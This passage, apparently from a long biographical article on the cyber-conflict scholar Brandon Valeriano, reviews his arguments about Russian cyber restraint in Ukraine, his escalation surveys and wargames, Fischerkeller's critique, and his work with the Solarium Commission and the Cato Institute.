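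On 7 March Valeriano and three co-authors published "Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyber warfare. Here's why" in the *Washington Post*. The next day he and Jensen published "A Russian Cyber War in Ukraine Was a Fantasy" in *The National Interest*, and on 17 March he and Erica Lonergan wrote there about what Ukraine showed about cyber defence. In another *National Interest* article that year, Valeriano wrote that Russia had shown "evident cyber restraint" and had launched only operations to disrupt and spy on Ukraine instead of coordinating a cyber offensive with the invasion.

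The second part of that was wrong, or at least too strong. About an hour before the invasion, Russia had disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's army used. Its hackers had also sent programs that erased data on Ukrainian computers. *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2023), from the European research network ECCRI, concluded that Russia had used cyber operations on an unprecedented scale and that later reporting had weakened the early scepticism.

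If Russia tried hard and achieved little, the difficulty of cyber operations explains the result better than restraint does. In CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, James Lewis attributed the limited effect mainly to Ukrainian defences that were better than expected. *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine* (2023), from the German research institute SWP, likewise found that Russia's opening attacks had failed against a resilient defender. It added that armies struggle to combine cyber and conventional attacks because malware takes a long time to develop, its effects are uncertain and the two kinds of operation move at different speeds. Only one of the obstacles it lists, the risk that damage will spread, resembles Valeriano's reasons for restraint.

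The war in Ukraine fits better with his other main claim, that cyber operations rarely decide anything. Kostyuk and Zhukov had earlier examined 1,841 cyber events there from 2013 to 2016 and found no discernible effect on the fighting. Gavin Wilde wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that nearly a decade of Russian cyber attacks and propaganda had failed to break Ukraine's will before Moscow turned to brute force.

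In 2023 Valeriano, Maness, Jensen and two colleagues published a longer study with CSIS, *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*. They predict that cyber operations will play a supporting role in major wars, and that great powers will get diminishing returns from them once the fighting starts, except in intelligence and deception. Commanders will prefer missiles, whose effects they can foresee, to malware that may not work. This argument is more defensible than the restraint argument because it holds whether Russia chose to do little or was unable to do more.

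This lesson still comes largely from one war. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that another conflict might go differently, because Russia's approach to cyber warfare was unusual and Ukraine had much outside help. Lindsay had made a similar point about the 2015 book, writing that a study of air power before the Second World War would have found no evidence that bombers could damage an industrial economy.

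DCID has no data for this debate yet, because version 2.0 stops in 2020. In 2022 the team said it was coding the war separately, with different sources. Valeriano's CV of September 2023 lists no later version, and none seems to have appeared since. For recent years researchers can use the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, whose *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024. That dataset is almost eight times as large as DCID, mainly because it isn't limited to operations by one rival state against another.

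## Marine Corps University, the Solarium Commission and the Cato Institute

### The Bren Chair

At Marine Corps University in Quantico, Virginia, Valeriano taught officers who might later plan cyber operations. He held a chair named after Donald Bren, a California property developer and former Marine officer. Private donors usually fund such chairs through the university's foundation, so the note "program ended" in his CV may mean only that the money ran out.

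The chair belonged to the Brute Krulak Center, the university's centre for innovation, and its title seems to have changed in 2019. Valeriano signed a Cato paper in January that year as chair of "Armed Politics", but C4ISRNET's *Why more research is needed to craft good cyber policy* (February 2020) gives the title as "Military Innovation". A third version, "Armed Conflict", is probably a mistake.

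According to the Marine Corps University Foundation, Valeriano lectured in all four of the university's schools, from the Expeditionary Warfare School, which mainly teaches captains, to the Marine Corps War College for senior officers. His CV also lists an elective on cyber warfare in 2017 and one on modern political warfare every year from 2018 to 2021. He also taught a course on the causes of war, the subject of his earlier research, and created the Krulak Fellows Program in 2020.

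In his first months in the chair he gave evidence to two legislatures. On 27 March 2017 he appeared before the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which was examining cyber security. A general election in June cut the inquiry short, and the committee did not publish its report, by then about critical infrastructure, until November 2018. On 10 May 2017 he spoke at a US Senate hearing on cyber threats to the United States. He was known by then for arguing that others exaggerated those threats, but that July he, Jensen and Maness published a *Washington Post* article headlined "Cyberwarfare has taken a new turn. Yes, it's time to worry."

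### Cyber operations in a crisis

DCID records how rivals behaved, but not what their leaders would have done without cyber weapons. Valeriano and Jensen tried to find out by experiment, and reported a large survey in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019).

Between December 2018 and January 2019, the polling company YouGov presented a hypothetical crisis to about 1,000 adults in each of three countries, the United States, Russia and Israel. The crisis involved Green and Purple, rival nuclear powers with evenly matched forces, a territorial dispute and a history of several recent crises. Jensen and Valeriano chose these features because earlier research had linked them to escalation. They varied whether a cyber incident had helped to start the crisis and whether respondents could choose cyber operations in reply. Respondents said whether Green should de-escalate,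 respond in proportion or escalate, and then recommended particular measures.

Adding up the counts in the brief gives these results, with a proportional response making up the rest:

| Respondents | De-escalate, with cyber options | De-escalate, without | Escalate, with cyber options | Escalate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.4% | 38.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Russia | 53.4% | 48.6% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
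| Israel | 45.2% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| All | 46.0% | 45.4% | 10.4% | 10.3% |

Cyber options made almost no difference overall. That counts against the fear that they make people more aggressive, but Jensen and Valeriano went further and called cyber operations a valuable "offramp", a way for a state to leave a crisis without going to war. They said Russians became keener to de-escalate when they had cyber options, but the evidence for this is weak. When the crisis had started with a cyber incident, 130 of 250 Russians with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 127 of 250 without them. Jensen and Valeriano marked only the first figure as significantly higher than expected. Their test compared each group with the average for all three countries, so it mostly measured a difference between nations. Israelis with cyber options were slightly less likely to want to de-escalate than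 those without.

The measures that people recommended give the offramp idea more support. Among those who wanted a proportional response, the number choosing a show of military force fell from 243 to 158 when cyber options were available. But the number choosing sanctions on individuals fell about as much, from 245 to 155. Adding options draws people away from all the existing ones, so the fall doesn't show that people were looking for something safer than force. Some of the cyber choices were also risky. Of the 77 Russians who had cyber options and wanted to escalate, 24 chose to attack the rival's nuclear command-and-control systems.

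Jensen and Valeriano also ran a wargame with 400 people, of whom 213 were students, 100 were in the military and 40 worked in government. Each player read a packet modeled on briefing papers for the US National Security Council and picked three responses from a list of 24, or 48 if the list included cyber operations. The researchers had scored every response for how escalatory it was. Of the 200 players with cyber options, 59 chose a set of responses with an above-average score, compared with 89 of the 200 without them.

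This is better evidence than the survey, since the gap is 15 percentage points and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the result depends on how the researchers scored escalation. Some players stole soldiers' personal data instead of sending ships and aircraft to test the rival's defences. The researchers treated the two as equally escalatory, but a real rival might not. The players also made only an opening move, with no opponent to respond, whereas a crisis usually escalates through a series of responses.

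The two researchers also had a real case. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes and the United States carried out two covert cyber operations against Iranian military targets. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, described the cyber operations as a middle course between killing people and backing down. They may have been, but the likely deaths gave Trump a separate reason to cancel the airstrikes, and he might have done so without a cyber option. The calm lasted only until January 2020, when the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops.

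### Fischerkeller's objections

Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, thought the offramp claim dangerous. In *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, Fischerkeller (2022) objected that the experiments couldn't support it. He argued that respondents had said whether they wanted to de-escalate before they saw any response options, so the research showed only which measures people preferred once they had decided. If he is right about the order of the questions, even the flat result in the table means less than it seems to, because options people hadn't yet seen could hardly have changed their answers.

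Fischerkeller also objected to how Jensen and Valeriano used DCID, a record of cyber operations between rivals. They had argued from it that such operations tend to give great powers a way to de-escalate. Fischerkeller replied that the data cover everyday competition, and that a crisis is different because the stakes are high, time is short and both sides think war is likely. He noted that an earlier study had found a crisis in only 23% of militarized disputes, and he found none in the cyber disputes. That count looks too low, since hackers attacked Georgian government websites during Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. But his objection still holds, because a few such cases are not enough to base crisis policy on.

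Fischerkeller also argued that cyber operations could make a crisis worse. Malware may spread further than its makers intended, and the victim of an accident is more likely to suspect an attack when war seems close. Reversible operations may be a mistake too, though they sound safer. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, he reasoned that a state gains the upper hand in a crisis by leaving its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A reversible operation lets the state that launched it back down, so the opponent may see weakness and press on.

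This part of his case is mostly deduction. He acknowledges that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a crisis between two nuclear-armed equals, so his prediction is as hard to check as the one he attacks. His best evidence comes from Jacquelyn Schneider's study of war games at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In five of the six games, officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes, often because they feared that cyber attacks would escalate the conflict. Jensen and Valeriano had cited the same games as a sign of caution. The games support the claim that leaders hold back in cyberspace, but they are hard to reconcile with the offramp claim, because people who think a cyber attack is more provocative than a bombing won't choose it to calm a crisis.

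The experiments barely touched on another danger, which arises because a state usually has to break into a network in advance to be able to attack it quickly. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a government that finds such an intrusion during a crisis might expect an attack and strike first, even if the intruder was only spying. This danger is plausible, but the same article reports that academic studies have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, in peace or in war.

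Valeriano's CV, which runs to September 2023, lists no direct reply to Fischerkeller. It does list an article with Jensen and Samuel Whitt that the *Journal of Peace Research* had conditionally accepted. The title, "How Cyber Operations Reduce Escalation", suggests that he had not changed his position.

### The Solarium Commission

When Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018, it asked for a comparison of three strategies, which were deterrence, international norms and persistent engagement. Persistent engagement is US Cyber Command's approach of continually contesting adversaries in their own and others' networks. The commission took its name from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival policies towards the Soviet Union. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher chaired the commission, and its members included legislators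 of both parties, officials and outside experts.

The commission's March 2020 report combined the three strategies under the name "layered cyber deterrence". Suppose a hostile government is considering blacking out an American city. The first layer is to shape its behaviour, for instance by agreeing with allies that power grids are off limits and that they will punish an attack together. The second is to deny it any benefit by making sure the grid company can restore power quickly. The third is to impose costs, which requires the United States to be able and willing to hit back and to disrupt hostile operations before they reach American networks.

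Several of the commission's proposals soon became law, including one for a National Cyber Director in the White House. It's hard to say how much of this was Valeriano's doing, because he was an adviser and the report was a collective work. The commission gave him an award for exceptionally meritorious service in August 2020. In a paper for a 2021 conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, he and Jensen described how the commission had developed its strategy. He became an adviser to its successor, Solarium Commission 2.0, in 2022.

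In his own contribution to the public discussion, *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, Valeriano (2020) wrote that experts knew very little about patterns of escalation in cyberspace, and that without such knowledge the United States could not contain the fallout from assertive operations. This was much more cautious than the brief of five months earlier, in which he and Jensen had concluded that cyber competition does not create new escalation risks. The caution fits the evidence better, and it also fits his remarks when they presented the survey in Washington that February. C4ISRNET reported that he complained that people in the field "make too many guesses" and called for research that combined several methods.

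### The dispute over persistent engagement

Valeriano had criticized the new American strategy before he advised the commission. He and Jensen published *The Myth of the Cyber Offense: The Case for Restraint* with the Cato Institute on 15 January 2019, about seven months before he became a fellow there. In March they published an article on Cyber Command's plan to stop enemies from achieving their objectives. According to Government Executive's summary, they warned that the plan might fail and could have unforeseen consequences.

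Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman of US Cyber Command and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati are among the main defenders of persistent engagement. In *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, they argue that because digital technology changes constantly, every state always has weaknesses that others can exploit. A state that waits for a major attack before responding will meanwhile lose a great deal through small thefts and intrusions, none serious enough to justify retaliation. They conclude that security depends on keeping the initiative, by anticipating how others will exploit one's own weaknesses while exploiting theirs.

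The three extended the argument in *Cyber Persistence and Campaigning*, a book that Oxford University Press scheduled for November 2026. They recommend running two kinds of campaign at once, one to gain an advantage in everyday competition and one to prepare for a crisis or war. A government that waits for a crisis before looking for a way into an enemy's networks will probably be too late. They don't think cyber resources work best as a substitute for conventional weapons in war or as a means of coercion in a crisis.

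Much of this is close to Valeriano's view. He and Jensen had called cyber operations "weak instruments of coercion", and both camps find that everyday cyber operations have not led to war, but they differ on why. If restraint has prevented escalation, a more active United States could cause it. Fischerkeller and his co-authors think instead that states competing in cyberspace tacitly keep below the level of armed conflict, and that constant contact helps them learn where the limits are. On that view, the United States can do more without much added risk. The DCID data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they end only two years after the change of strategy.

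Valeriano's evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate weakens his own argument for avoiding them because they might. He can still argue that they achieve little, but persistent engagement is meant to stop an adversary from building up gains, and it can do that without winning any concession. Its defenders can't easily measure its success, however, because nobody can count the thefts that would otherwise have happened. In December 2020 a security firm discovered that Russian spies had entered the networks of several US government agencies through SolarWinds software. Two years of persistent engagement had not prevented the breach, though perhaps no strategy would have.

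Valeriano did not oppose the approach in every form. In the Atlantic Council brief, he and Jensen wrote that the ability to send signals short of war "lends credence to the idea of defending forward", the Pentagon's name for disrupting hostile operations at their source. The Solarium strategy he advised on kept the idea as part of its third layer.

### Two meanings of restraint

At Cato, Valeriano also wrote in favour of foreign policy restraint, the position that the United States should use military force less and take on fewer commitments abroad. His argument about cyber restraint was separate, and led him to advise states to keep using little cyber force.

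Valeriano wrote most of his work on foreign policy restraint with Eric Gomez, a Cato colleague. In May 2020 they published a white paper, *Building a Modern Military*, with Christopher Preble and Lauren Sandler. Articles on defence spending followed. One opposed a plan for a 530-ship navy, and another called on Congress to abolish the separate fund for overseas operations, which let the Pentagon spend money outside its regular budget. In November 2020 Valeriano and Gomez predicted that President-elect Biden would practise restraint "by circumstance, not design", and in January 2021 they urged him to adopt it as a policy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Valeriano still argued for restraint in a May 2022 article, "Russia's Saber-Rattling Still Warrants American Restraint". Two weeks earlier he had published "How Cyber Restraint Makes Us All Safer" in the same magazine.

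One can hold either view without the other. Someone who wants to bring American troops home might welcome cyber operations as a cheap way to keep some influence, and someone who wants strong alliances might think hacking reckless. The two views can also conflict, as in the Iran case, where Valeriano and Jensen favoured less military force and more cyber force by praising a cyber attack as an alternative to airstrikes. The views also rest on different evidence. DCID can be used to study how states behave in cyberspace, but not to work out how many ships the US Navy needs.

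### Work since 2021

After the chair ended, Valeriano wrote increasingly about measurement. Two journal articles from 2022 covered the need for better data on cyber threats and the failings of the "offence-defence balance", the idea that technology favours either attackers or defenders. He was also working on two books, one on cyber restraint and one on escalation. In 2022 he also published five articles in *The Diplomat* on Korean pop music, most of them with Aleydis Nissen, about its place in South Korea's foreign influence and whether the band BTS would have to do military service.

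On 20 March 2023 he gave evidence to the Canadian Senate's committee on national security, defence and veterans affairs about cyber threats to Canada's defence infrastructure. In May he spoke at a workshop on cyber security in the Danish parliament, and in June he became a visiting researcher at the Royal Danish Defence College. He kept that post when he joined Seton Hall in August.

By 2023 he seems to have lost some of his faith in international rules. In 2015 he had argued in *The Conversation* that cyberspace needed written rules that everyone accepted, and the 2019 brief still called for new norms to set clear red lines. In September 2023 he and Jeppe Jacobsen published "The false promise of cyber conventions" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its subtitle was about why Western countries were losing and how they should respond.
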